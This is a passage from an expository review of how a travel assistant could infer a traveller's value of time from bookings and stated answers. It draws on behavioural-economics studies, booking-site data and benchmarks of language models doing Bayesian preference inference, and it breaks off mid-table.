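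A travel assistant would run into this problem if it treated answers to "What would you pay to save an hour?" as further measurements of the v behind the traveller's bookings. Suppose the traveller answers $60 but books as if an hour were worth $30. If the assistant gives both kinds of evidence equal weight, it will settle on $45 and grow more confident as more of both arrives, although $45 predicts neither the bookings nor the answers. GUIDE could make this mistake because it updates the same weights from remarks and choices. It would be safer to estimate how far this person's stated amounts usually are from the amounts their bookings imply.

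The assistant could also point out the conflict. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 people who had played for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after seeing how someone could use their answers to take all their points, and two insisted that both answers were right. Most of them were willing to settle on one ranking, although the interviewers pressed them harder than a booking service should.

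### Adding a flight nobody wants

Under the logit rule, adding an option to a menu can only make each of the others less likely to be chosen. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found exceptions. They gave 153 business students choices between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film, with each option described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50. Another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a third beer, at $1.80 with a rating of 40. The third beer is a decoy because it has a lower rating than the first at the same price, but is cheaper than the second.

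Almost nobody chose the decoys, but adding them raised the share of people who chose the similar, better option by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The effect ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets.

Suppose a traveller values an hour at $40, so is indifferent between flight A ($370, 5 hours) and flight B ($290, 7 hours). The menu also includes a 5-hour flight at $400, which is a decoy for A. If the decoy raises the chance of booking A from 50% to 59%, and the traveller otherwise books B, an assistant that compares the two shares using a noise scale of $40 will infer that the traveller values an hour at about $47. It will make this error even if it has stored the whole menu, because the logit rule does not allow a decoy to raise the chance of booking A.

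The decoy effect may depend on how options are presented. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) reported 38 studies. They found a significant effect in four of the five studies that presented every feature only as a number, and in two of five that added a picture or description to the numbers. They found no significant effect in any of the 27 studies where people saw or experienced at least one feature directly, or learned about it without a number.

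In one comparison, 240 people chose between televisions. When picture quality was a rating, adding a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57%. When people judged quality from sample images, the target's share fell from 53% to 35% with the decoy. That fall was only marginally significant and did not recur in an online repeat with about 4,000 people. In another study, 129 people saw photographs of the decor and chose between hotel rooms at $120 and $180. Adding a slightly less attractive room at $180 did not help the better $180 room, whose share went from 70% to 67%.

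Later work hasn't fully settled how widely the effect applies. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) cites two further papers that raised doubts about it.

These results are more reassuring for hotels than for flights, because hotel sites show photographs while a flight search returns a table of prices, times and stops. But Huber and colleagues expected decoys to matter less with more options or features, because people are less likely to notice that one option is worse. A long list of flights may therefore be safer than a shortlist of three. An assistant that makes shortlists can leave out any flight that is worse than another on the list in some respect and better in none. This loses almost no information about v, because travellers should prefer the better flight whatever they would pay to save an hour.

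### Arbitrary prices that look like preferences

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) is the source of Armstrong and Mindermann's example of people whose social security numbers affected what they would pay. The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. The sales could be real, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

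The table divides the students into fifths by their digits. The ratios are calculated from the average amounts in each group.

| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Keyboard relative to trackball | Rare wine relative to average wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Second | $11.82 | $26.82 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Third | $13.45 | $29.27 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Fourth | $21.18 | $34.55 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
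| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The amounts roughly tripled from the lowest fifth to the highest, but the ratios showed no trend. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the better wine more than the other. The students seem to have known which product they preferred and roughly by how much, but not what either was worth in dollars.

Ariely and colleagues propose that a person starts with a range of prices they might accept. The first decision within that range may depend on something irrelevant, such as a number the person has just heard, and later decisions stay consistent with that first one. The person's choices then look as if they came from stable preferences. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of an arbitrary first choice and consistent later ones coherent arbitrariness.

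Researchers tested this account with an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. After hearing it for 30 seconds, some of the 132 participants said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. All of them then named their own price. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. The gap did not shrink over nine rounds, even though people kept hearing the noise and saw the same range of prices. Both groups also asked for more money for longer noises, in about the same proportions. In a separate experiment with 53 people, bidding against each other in an auction did not remove the gap either.

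The first suggested price influenced people's answers the most. In another experiment, 44 people heard three different noises, with suggested prices of 10, 50 and 90 cents in either rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had seen all three prices, and the rising group had just seen the highest. That group still asked for less (45 cents) than the people who had started at 90 cents (63 cents).

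If an assistant first asks whether the traveller would pay $150 to avoid a stop, that number could affect every dollar amount the traveller gives afterwards. Suppose the traveller would otherwise have valued an hour at $30 and avoiding a stop at $15, but now says $60 and $30. Avoiding a stop is worth half an hour in both cases, so the assistant will correctly judge how the traveller trades stops against time. But the traveller should take flight B if an hour is worth $30 to them, and flight A if it is worth $60.

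Asking more questions of the same kind may not reveal the problem, because the answers are consistent with each other. The assistant could also mistake the effect of its own question for the effect of an employer paying for the trip, since both raise every dollar amount by the same proportion.

The effect may be weaker for people who fly often and know what flights usually cost. Each experiment also ran in a single session, so the results don't show whether a number from one trip would still affect choices on the next. It would be sensible to ask how a traveller ranks features before mentioning any prices, and to learn the dollar amounts mostly from bookings at real fares.

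### Asking the same people again

In the decoy experiment, Huber and colleagues also had 93 students repeat their choices two weeks later with the decoys removed. Leaving out the few cases in which someone had chosen the decoy, 432 of 541 choices (80%) were the same. About 58% would have matched if the students had all shared the same tastes and chosen independently each time, at the average rates for each product. Differences in taste between students therefore lasted from one session to the next.

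For a choice between two options, 80% agreement is what one would expect if a person took their preferred option about 89% of the time:

0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80

Under the logit rule, this corresponds to options whose utilities differ by about twice the noise scale. Huber and colleagues suspected that some students simply repeated their earlier choices, which would make the students look more consistent than they were.

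The 109 changed answers also give a rough idea of how much of the inconsistency came from the decoy. In 69 cases, the student chose the target when the decoy was present and the other option when it was gone. In 40 cases, the reverse happened. If the decoy had made no difference, the two numbers should have been about equal. The excess of 29 is about a quarter of the total, so most of the changes look like ordinary inconsistency. The decoy raised the target's share by only 3 points in these repeated choices, compared with 9 between separate groups.

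Surveys about travel time and cost provide less direct evidence. *Can repeated surveys reveal the variation of the value of travel time* (2023) compares national studies in the Netherlands and Sweden that researchers repeated after 13 and 14 years. At a given income, the estimated value of time had mostly fallen. But the explanation that best fits the evidence is that the true value had risen with incomes, and that changes in the methods and in the people surveyed hid the increase. National averages also can't show whether one traveller's tastes changed, since some people's value of time could have risen while other people's fell.

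The kind of decision also seems to matter. *Comparing values of travel time obtained from residential, workplace and short-term decisions* (2018) finds that for commuting, the value of time differed by about half between everyday travel choices and choices about where to live or work. If people have one underlying value of time, the surveys aren't measuring it the same way. An assistant should therefore be cautious about using what a client has said about a long commute to choose their flights.

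The most useful study for an assistant would offer the same travellers similar menus many months apart. The Swissmetro answers can't show whether tradeoffs stay stable for that long, because each person gave all their answers in a single survey, where coherent arbitrariness would also make their tradeoffs look steady.

### Consistent choices and lasting tastes

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a revealed preference test on 1,182 Dutch adults from a panel designed to represent the population. In each of 25 rounds, a person divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one of them, picked at random, would pay out. The relative price of the two accounts changed each round. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the person what they had earned in it.

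Choi and colleagues scored each person's consistency in the same way as for the traveller with two hotel budgets, who scored 0.875. The average score was 0.881, so the average person's budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove the contradictions. Younger people and those with more education and income scored higher. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even after the researchers accounted for income, education and other characteristics. This suggests that the scores measure a lasting ability to make decisions.

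A high consistency score in one sitting does not show that a person's tastes will last. Choi and colleagues note that people can choose consistently by following a simple rule that may not reflect what they want. For example, someone who always splits the money evenly between the accounts would look quite consistent.

Newer evidence suggests that a person's consistency depends on the setting. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,055 frequent customers of a Chinese supermarket chain a similar 22-round task and compared the results with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The average consistency scores were almost the same, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the shop, but a person's score in one was essentially uncorrelated with their score in the other. Among 938 customers with four years of records, scores from different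 pairs of years had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19.

These scores measure how orderly people's choices were, so a low correlation does not mean that their tastes changed. To test tastes more directly, Chen and colleagues also scored each person's purchases in two situations separately and then together. If the person's tastes differed between the situations, combining the two sets of purchases should lower the score by more than combining two random halves of the same purchases.

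| Situations compared | Average drop in score | Drop with random halves | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and autumn | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Mealtimes and other times | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.004 |
| Discounted and full-price purchases | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Working days and days off | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.207 |
| 2019 and 2020 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.105 |

Tastes differed by season, time of day and whether the goods were on sale. Customers leaned more towards vegetables in spring, for example. The researchers found no clear change from year to year, although their test could have missed a small one. The pattern looks more like variation with the occasion than lasting drift, and even the clear differences were small. A travel assistant therefore has reason to record the season and purpose of a trip before concluding that a client's tastes have changed.

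### A range instead of an exact value

Neither account alone explains all of this evidence. Random error around fixed weights can't explain why people systematically put higher prices on bets they rejected, or why the digits of their social security number could triple what they would pay for a trackball. But 80% of choices stayed the same after two weeks and the removal of a decoy, and nearly everyone ranked the keyboard above the trackball whatever their digits were. Both results would be unlikely if people built their preferences from scratch each time.

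Ariely and colleagues' idea of a range fits better. Suppose a traveller values an hour at between $30 and $60, with no exact figure inside that range. They will reliably take the faster flight when saving an hour costs $15 and the slower one when it costs $100. At $45, the choice may depend on the first fare they saw or on which other flights were listed. The logit rule also predicts less reliable choices near the break-even point, but it treats the errors as independent, so they average out over many bookings. If the same anchor affects a whole series of bookings, the errors won't average out, and the assistant will become confident in an estimate that partly reflects the anchor.

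Rankings look the most stable. In the noise experiments, another group of 90 people compared the noise with annoyances such as missing a bus or having a blood test. Their social security numbers affected how much money they wanted for listening to it, but not where they ranked the noise.

Ratios between prices are the next most stable, though less so than the table of products suggests. The same 90 people said how much they would want to be paid to listen to noises lasting 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Those who began with the shortest noise asked for 1.9 times as much for the longest as for the shortest, while those who began with the longest asked for 2.6 times as much. In both groups, the first price seems to have influenced the later ones. An assistant that asks about a short delay before a long one may therefore get a different ratio from one that asks in the opposite order.

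Absolute amounts of money, including v, are the least stable. An assistant can probably trust that a traveller values nonstop flights above aisle seats for longer than it can trust a figure of $46 an hour. It could therefore keep a fairly wide range for v, even after many bookings. When the cost of saving an hour is well outside that range, it could book without asking, and when the cost is inside the range, it could show the traveller both flights.

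## What records of real bookings and trips show

Bookings at real fares are probably the best evidence about v, but nobody chose the options travelers saw to be informative, and most people travel too rarely to leave much of a record.

### How few bookings most people make

Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi (2018) describe how the accommodation site Booking.com tailors its pages in *Learning to Match*. They write that most people travel only once or twice a year, and that by the time a guest returns, their preferences may have changed so much that older history is "usually irrelevant". They assume this in their design rather than measure it, and it may not hold for people who fly every week. But in the eight months of hotel searches on the travel site Expedia that Ursu (2016) analyses in the doctoral dissertation *The Power of Rankings*, only about 7,500 of 166,036 searches included any information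 about earlier purchases, and that was just an average price and star rating.

In the earlier shrinkage example, a traveller's own history made up half of the estimate after four trips. Someone who flies twice a year would need two years to take that many.

Bernardi, Kamps and colleagues (2015), in *The Continuous Cold Start Problem in e-Commerce Recommender Systems*, describe why users of Booking.com may never become familiar to the system. People book rarely, and their needs change, for example from youth hostels to family resorts. The same person may book both business trips and holidays, and the site may not recognise a returning guest who uses another device. An assistant that works for one person should always know who its client is and can ask what a trip is for, but it still has to cope with rare bookings and changing needs.

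Booking.com built models of the user's current visit. Some of them estimate how flexible the user is about dates, destination, price and other features, and the site suggests different dates only to people who seem flexible about them. Being flexible about a feature resembles giving it a small weight in a tradeoff, but a flexibility estimate, like a stored fact such as "prefers aisle seats", doesn't show how much money the preference is worth to the user.

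Other models predict what kind of trip the user is planning. Many parents forget to include their children in the search and find out late that the hotel they want has no room for them, so the site reminds users to add children when they seem to be planning a family trip. A third group of models reorders the results based on what the person scrolls past, opens or ignores. In a contest based on logs from the hotel site trivago, Huang et al. (2019) found that the most important features described the current session, especially the user's last action. Such features can help predict the current booking even if they are no use for predicting one a year later.

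Even a simple trait like flexibility is hard to measure from a log. Mavridis and colleagues could define it as the number of dates a user looks at, or as the chance that the user books different dates from the ones on the screen. The second definition works only for users who book something, so a model trained on it may misjudge everyone else. An assistant that learns from bookings has the same problem when a traveller sees the fares and decides to stay at home. That decision is evidence of what the trip was worth to them, but a list of bookings doesn't include it.

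Everyday journeys leave much longer records than bookings do. *IntTravel* (2026) covers 162.8 million users of the Chinese map app Amap, with an average of 25 actions each over 90 days. Someone who books two trips a year would take more than twelve years to make 25 bookings. Many of the actions are searches and clicks, which don't commit the user to anything, but the log also includes the user's chosen means of travel, the time and the weather.

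### Individual tastes in restaurants

People choose where to eat lunch often enough for researchers to study individuals. *Estimating Heterogeneous Consumer Preferences for Restaurants and Travel Time* (Athey, Blei and colleagues, 2018) used phone locations from the San Francisco Bay Area between January and October 2017. It took the place where each person usually spent weekday mornings as their starting point, and counted a lunch visit when a phone sent at least two signals from a restaurant, more than three minutes apart, between 11:30 and 1:30. This gave 106,889 visits by 9,188 people to 4,924 restaurants, or about 12 visits per person.

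Their model gives person u this utility from restaurant i in week w:

U = λ_i + θ_u · α_i + μ_i · δ_w − (γ_u · β_i) × log(distance) + error

Here λ is the restaurant's general popularity, and the term with μ and δ lets it change from week to week. Each restaurant has 80 hidden traits α, which the model infers from who eats there and from the restaurant's cuisine, price range and star rating. Each person has 80 matching tastes θ, and 16 numbers γ that describe how much distance puts that person off. β lets the effect of distance depend on the restaurant. The errors are distributed so that choices follow the logit rule.

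A dozen visits can't determine 96 numbers about a person. Much of each estimate must therefore come from other people who eat at the same places, as in hierarchical Bayes. Athey and colleagues compared the model with a plain logit in which everyone has the same tastes, using visits they had kept out of the estimation.

| Where the restaurant the person chose came in the model's ranking | Plain logit | Model with individual tastes |
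|---|---|---|
| First | 3.1% | 20.5% |
| Among the first five | 11.4% | 35.5% |
| Among the first ten | 17.5% | 42.2% |

Only part of this large gain comes from knowing the person. The plain logit also has no popularity term, so it can't account for a restaurant that is busier than its category, price and rating would suggest. Better evidence for personalisation is that the full model was much more accurate for people with many visits than for people with few, while the plain logit was not.

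People also differed in how far they would travel. On average, a restaurant 1% further away was about 1.4% less likely to get the visit. This figure varied more across people for a given restaurant (standard deviation 0.60) than across restaurants for a given person (0.30), so willingness to travel seems to depend more on the diner than on the restaurant. The model can't show whether the same person will travel further on a quiet Friday than before a meeting, because it assumes their sensitivity to distance is the same every day.

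The phone data also don't show who chose the restaurant. Four colleagues who always eat together at a noodle restaurant would all appear to like noodles, even if the same person chooses every time.

### Habit or taste

The restaurant model has no term for habit, so eating at the same cafe every Tuesday counts only as evidence of liking the cafe. The same problem can arise with airlines, where a repeat booking may reflect a stable liking for the airline or an effect of the previous booking.

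Suppose airlines X and Y always offer equally good flights at the same fare. In one population, half the travellers choose X 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time, whatever they flew last. In another, every traveller has a 68% chance of repeating their last choice. Travellers in both populations book the same airline as last time in 68% of cases, but researchers can tell the populations apart by also looking at each traveller's third booking.

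| First two bookings | Chance of X next, if tastes differ | Chance of X next, if habit |
|---|---|---|
| X, then X | 76% | 68% |
| Y, then X | 50% | 68% |
| X, then Y | 50% | 32% |
| Y, then Y | 24% | 32% |

If a traveller's tastes are stable, only the number of earlier bookings with each airline helps predict the next one, but if habit also affects the choice, the order of those bookings matters too. An analyst can therefore shuffle the order of each person's purchases and check whether the apparent habit disappears. Discounts offer another test, because if a traveller switches to an airline during a sale and stays after the fare goes back up, the purchase itself seems to have made them more likely to choose that airline.

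Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, studied this problem with packaged consumer goods. People were more likely to choose a brand they had bought before, even after a very flexible model accounted for differences in taste between people. Temporary tastes that last for several purchases, such as a few weeks of wanting something sweeter, did not explain the pattern either. Loyalty, in which buying a brand makes a person like it more, explained the data better than the effort of searching for alternatives or learning about the products.

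The reason a traveller keeps booking airline X matters for an assistant. If they have become attached to X, flying with it again has some value to them. If they kept booking X only because comparing airlines was tedious, an assistant that compares them all removes that reason, and their past bookings overstate how much they would pay to fly with X. The effort of comparing options may well matter more for flights than for groceries.

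Loyalty schemes also make past bookings harder to interpret. Suppose a traveller pays $25 more to fly with airline X because the trip earns points worth $30 to them. They are choosing X for the points, not out of habit or a liking for the airline, and may switch as soon as the scheme becomes less generous. The assistant can account for this by subtracting the value of the points from the fare, but only if it has information about the membership.

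Estimates of habit also depend heavily on the method. The first purchase in a record is rarely the person's first ever, so their earlier history is unknown. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues) shows that common shortcuts for handling this gap can bias the estimated effect of habit by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long records. *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices* (Pakes, Porter and colleagues, 2021) allows each person a separate taste for each health plan and finds much smaller switching costs than standard methods do. Some of what looks like habit in a simpler model is therefore probably taste.

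One client will rarely have enough bookings to show the effect of habit. In the example above, telling a 50% chance from a 68% chance with reasonable confidence would take about 60 bookings that each followed a switch of airline. An assistant could instead estimate the usual strength of habit across all its clients and add it to the utility formula as a bonus for the airline a person flew last.

### The effect of position on a list

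People book hotels near the top of a list more often, but sites put the hotels they expect people to like near the top. An ordinary log therefore can't show how much the position itself contributes. Expedia separated the two effects in an experiment by showing hotels in random order to about a third of the users in the dataset.

In the published version of *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2018) found that a hotel's position on the list affected whether people clicked on it but had no detectable effect on whether they booked it after clicking. According to the dissertation, a hotel in the first five places was about 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than a similar hotel below twentieth place. Under Expedia's usual ranking, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click, because better hotels tended to be ranked higher.

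People might click near the top because looking further down takes effort, or because they assume that the best hotels come first. Ursu used advertisements to separate these explanations. Expedia often filled the 5th, 11th, 17th and 23rd places with a discounted offer for an unnamed hotel. The offer pushed the next hotel down a place without changing its rank among the hotels, so people had no new reason to think it worse. They still clicked on it less, which suggests that the effort of searching affects where people click.

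The published estimate of the average effect of one place on the list is $1.92. Earlier studies without random orderings produced estimates as high as $35.

Suppose a traveller books the first hotel on a list, at $150 a night, although a similar hotel in fifteenth place costs $140. A model that assumes they considered both will infer that something about the first hotel was worth an extra $10 to them. At $1.92 a place, however, looking at the cheaper hotel took extra effort equivalent to about $27, so the traveller may have had no preference for the first.

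Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, analyses 51,510 searches from the same data in which hotels were listed in random order. Moving a hotel from the middle of an average list to the top raised its chance of being booked by about 0.10 percentage points, which is 38% of the average chance of 0.27%.

With other features held at their averages, moving up one place on the list helped a hotel in the cheapest tenth of prices about five times as much as one in the most expensive tenth. Ignoring position can therefore distort the weight on price, not just add noise. If a site puts its cheap hotels far down the list, many guests will miss them and will look less sensitive to price than they are.

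Greminger explains these results with a model in which people see only the first few hotels and then decide repeatedly whether to scroll further, open a hotel's page or stop. A hotel that someone never scrolled to was effectively not one of their options. The Expedia data don't record how far people scrolled, so Greminger has to infer it from their clicks and bookings. An assistant that shows options on its own screen could record which ones appeared.

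A booking has to be compared with hotels that the person saw but didn't open, as well as those they opened, with some allowance for hotels they probably missed. Position no longer mattered among the hotels a person had opened, but only 7% of the Expedia searches included clicks on two or more hotels. In most of the others, the person had already rejected every alternative on the basis of the list.

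These searches date from 2012 and 2013. Expedia released only searches with at least one click and included a larger share of those that ended in a booking, so the sample leaves out people who looked at the list and gave up. They may have been the least willing to search, in which case the true effect of position is larger. Position should matter less for an assistant that offers three flights on one screen than for a site that lists thirty hotels. The assistant could also vary the order of near-equal options to help measure the remaining effect, with little harm to the traveller.

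### What the trip is for and who pays

Suppose a traveller makes eight work trips a year, on which they choose as if an hour were worth $80, and two holiday trips, on which they choose as if it were worth $25. The average over all ten trips is $69, which would lead an assistant to suggest fast, expensive flights for the holidays. Separate estimates for work and holiday trips would avoid this, but the assistant would have only two new bookings a year from which to learn the holiday value.

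Bernardi and colleagues consider context one of the most promising solutions to this difficulty. Context-based systems base their recommendations on what other people did in similar circumstances, such as the same location, season, weather or device. Other people's holidays may predict this traveller's next holiday better than the traveller's own work trips do. The method fails when the circumstances are new to the system, and it leaves out whatever is particular to the person. Hierarchical Bayes could combine other people's choices with the person's own, using the average holiday traveller as the starting guess.

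Travelling with family changes the total cost of a faster flight and the value of the time it saves, as well as the traveller's preferences. Suppose a parent values their own hour at $60 and an hour for each of the other three family members at $20. Travelling alone, they would pay $80 extra to save two hours. For the whole family, the faster flight costs $320 extra and saves time worth $240, so they book the slower one. An assistant that looked only at the fare per person would wrongly conclude that the parent values their own hour at less than $40.

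When an employer pays, the booking also reflects the employer's rules. SAP's *Deliver smarter travel recommendations with AI* (2025) describes a corporate booking tool that ranks options by both company policy and the traveller's preferences. SAP is advertising its own product and gives no figures on how closely the ranking matches what travellers want. But company rules limit what an assistant can learn from bookings, as with the portal that hides business class, so the assistant should record the policy and treat forbidden flights as options the traveller didn't have.

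Santos-Pascual, Ríos Insua and Angulo (2026), in *A Two-Level Plackett-Luce Model for Preference Modeling in Smart Mobility Platforms*, build the circumstances of a trip into the weights. Their system shows a person eight routes, described by total time, cost and walking time. It chooses among them by the logit formula, which is what the Plackett-Luce model reduces to when the data show only a person's top choice. A second level sets the weights:

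weight on feature j = exp(a_j · z) / Σ_k exp(a_k · z)

Here z lists the person's age group, the economic level of their postcode, whether bad weather is forecast, how much time they have and any disability. The numbers a are the same for everyone, and the system learns them from all users' choices. In the main estimate, bad weather multiplied the weight on walking time, relative to total time, by about 19, and each step up in disability level multiplied it by about 27.

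The model picked the chosen route 16.56% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. The gain is probably small partly because of the model's formula. The weights must add up to one and there is no separate noise scale, so the model can't represent a very consistent person. It typically gives even its top route only a 15–25% chance. Santos-Pascual and colleagues think the choices also depend on features missing from their data.

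They call their tests simulations and have released synthetic data for privacy reasons, so these numbers are weak evidence about how people behave in the rain. The model also doesn't learn individual tastes. Two people with the same z get the same weights, even if one has taken the cheapest route every day for a year and the other has never taken it. An assistant would need to add a personal term and update it from the client's own choices.

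### Records of flight choices

A reservation lists the flights a traveller took but not the ones they turned down. *Deep Choice Model Using Pointer Networks for Airline Itinerary Prediction* (2018) recovered the missing options by matching reservations to search logs by date, flight number and route, which gave the list of itineraries each traveller saw. For legal reasons, it used no personal features such as age or gender. Each session contains a single booking. Data of this kind can show how travellers in general weigh price, connections and airline, but it can't show how much one person's earlier bookings would help predict the next.

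The match also depends on how complete the search log is. A traveller who compared fares on three sites and booked on the last will appear to have seen only one menu. E-mail receipts can combine purchases from different sellers, but they leave out the menus. *Travel the World* (2016) used such receipts to predict how soon after booking a flight a person would book a rental. Predictions from age and gender were 14% more accurate than always giving the most common answer, and a logistic regression that also used past bookings was 23% more accurate. This suggests that personal history helps modestly, but the two methods also differ in form, so history may account for only part of the difference. The timing of a rental also reveals little about what someone would pay to save an hour.

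Flight records can also mislead because people often search on one day and book on another. If the log closes in between, the traveller will appear to have rejected a flight they were still considering. Huang, Zhuangzhuoran and colleagues address this problem in *DCRNet*, a system for ranking itineraries. They say most travel platforms still rank flights by fixed rules or rudimentary models of user preferences.

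Public competitions have not always focused on returning customers either. *Booking.com RecSys RecTour 2024 Challenge* (Livne and Fainman, 2024) describes a contest in which entrants had to match 1.6 million hotel reviews to guests and accommodations. The organisers had new users in mind, so the guest information included details such as country and whether the guest was travelling as a couple.

Bellogín, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory*, name outdated and sparse datasets as one of three main limitations of travel recommenders. The Expedia searches, for example, were about thirteen years old when Greminger revised the analysis of them in March 2026, and they contain too little history to link one person's trips. They therefore can't show whether the same guest would make the same tradeoff a year later, though their random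 orderings still make them valuable for measuring the effect of position.

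## Tests of language models that infer preferences from choices

Booking records show what people chose but not their true weights, so researchers can't check an estimate of v against them. In a simulation, researchers set the weights themselves and can measure how well a language model infers them. The main test of this kind is a flight-booking task developed from a study of what people's remarks reveal.

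### What a remark adds to a choice

In Lin and colleagues' booking game, one player described the flight they wanted, and a model inferred the player's hidden weights. Suppose the player asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also the most expensive. The choice alone suggests the player likes JetBlue, high prices or both. The wording suggests the airline is what matters, since the player could have asked for the expensive flight instead.

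The most accurate model assumed that players choose their words with two aims, to get the right flight now and to describe their tastes for later:

P(remark | weights, menu) = α × P(remark | aim is the right flight) + (1 − α) × P(remark | aim is to describe tastes)

With α set at 0.5, this model was right 59.1% of the time. A system that knew three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the other five, would have been right 60.2% of the time, so a handful of remarks was almost as useful as three exact weights. Choosing the better reading of each remark in hindsight would have raised the model's accuracy to 62.9%, so treating both aims as equally important every time lost some information.

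The model also had to identify which flight each remark referred to, and it was right only 74% of the time. An assistant that sees the booking itself doesn't need to do this.

### A flight task with a known answer

Qiu and colleagues tested an assistant that sees a simulated traveller's choices but no remarks. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one and then learns which one the traveller wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and the traveller's weight on each feature is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative weight on price means the traveller prefers cheap flights, and a positive one means they prefer expensive flights. Excluding the traveller whose weights are all 0, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible travellers. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right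 a third of the time.

The standard for comparison is a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly, dropping every set of weights that doesn't fit a choice. One choice from three flights leaves about a third of the sets at best. Several sets usually remain after all five rounds, so even this program makes mistakes.

| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
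| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People acting as the assistant | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

(The numbers ending in B are model sizes in billions of parameters. The 720 human participants worked with 48 of the simulated travellers.)

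Most of the eight language models barely improved after the first round. Llama 3 70B was the main exception and improved more than the people did. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025 and are now several generations old.

The simulated population also made the task hard. Two in five of these travellers prefer expensive flights, and just as many prefer long ones. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a plain-language account of the study, that language models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That is a reasonable first guess about real people, but it is wrong for three in five of these travellers. A good learner would drop the assumption as evidence against it built up.

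Qiu and colleagues tried several ways to help Gemma 2 9B. Its recommendations were right 39% of the time after five rounds when they asked it to reason step by step, and 37% of the time when they extended the conversation to 30 rounds. Even when they gave it the exact assistant's beliefs about the traveller in words, it was right only 38% of the time. The model was therefore poor at using an estimate of someone's tastes, as well as at forming one.

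*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with film ratings. Seven models saw 50 ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then had to identify the type and predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so this is further evidence about the same generation of models, not current ones.

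### Learning from an uncertain guesser

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models to imitate the exact assistant, a method they call Bayesian teaching. It has three steps:

1. Simulate ten five-round conversations with each of the 624 travellers, which makes 6,240 in all.
2. In every round, let the exact assistant recommend a flight based on the choices so far, then reveal what the traveller wanted.
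3. Train the language model to produce the same recommendation from the same conversation.

The language model is given only the recommendations, not the probabilities behind them. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
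|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

These are accuracies after five rounds. Training on the exact assistant's recommendations works better than training on correct answers, even though the assistant is often wrong, especially in early rounds. This is probably because the correct answer often depends on information the model doesn't have. Suppose two travellers both choose a cheap nonstop flight over an expensive one with a stop, one for the price and the other to avoid the stop. The next menu offers a cheap flight with a stop and an expensive nonstop. A model trained on correct answers is given identical conversations followed by opposite recommendations. The exact assistant has the same evidence in both cases, so it makes the same recommendation, and the model can learn how that recommendation follows from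 the evidence.

In principle, a model should be able to learn the same thing from enough correct answers, because the conflicting recommendations would appear in the right proportions. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement from adding more training examples, so a shortage of data may not be the whole explanation.

Two experiments with Gemma ruled out simpler explanations. The first tested whether mistakes in the training data help by stopping the model from memorising answers. Gemma was trained on correct answers with 40% replaced by random wrong ones, and it reached only 45%. The second tested whether the exact assistant's training data helped because the assistant's starting guess matched the simulated population. When the assistant was given a starting guess opposite to Gemma's own, the trained model still reached 66%. The pattern of updating therefore seems to matter more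 than either the errors or the starting guess.

Bayesian teaching also made Gemma more sensitive to how informative a menu was, for example when two flights differed in only one feature. With the most informative menus, though, the exact assistant became almost perfect while the trained model's performance levelled off. The training conversations had covered all 624 sets of traveller preferences, so only the menus in the test were new.

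### Stating beliefs and letting a program choose

Language models are poor at acting on an estimate of someone's preferences, so a separate program could do that part. Qiu and colleagues asked each model to rate the traveller's preference for each feature from 1 to 5. A program then converted the ratings into weights and picked the best flight.

| Model | Language model chooses | Program chooses from the model's stated beliefs |
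|---|---|---|
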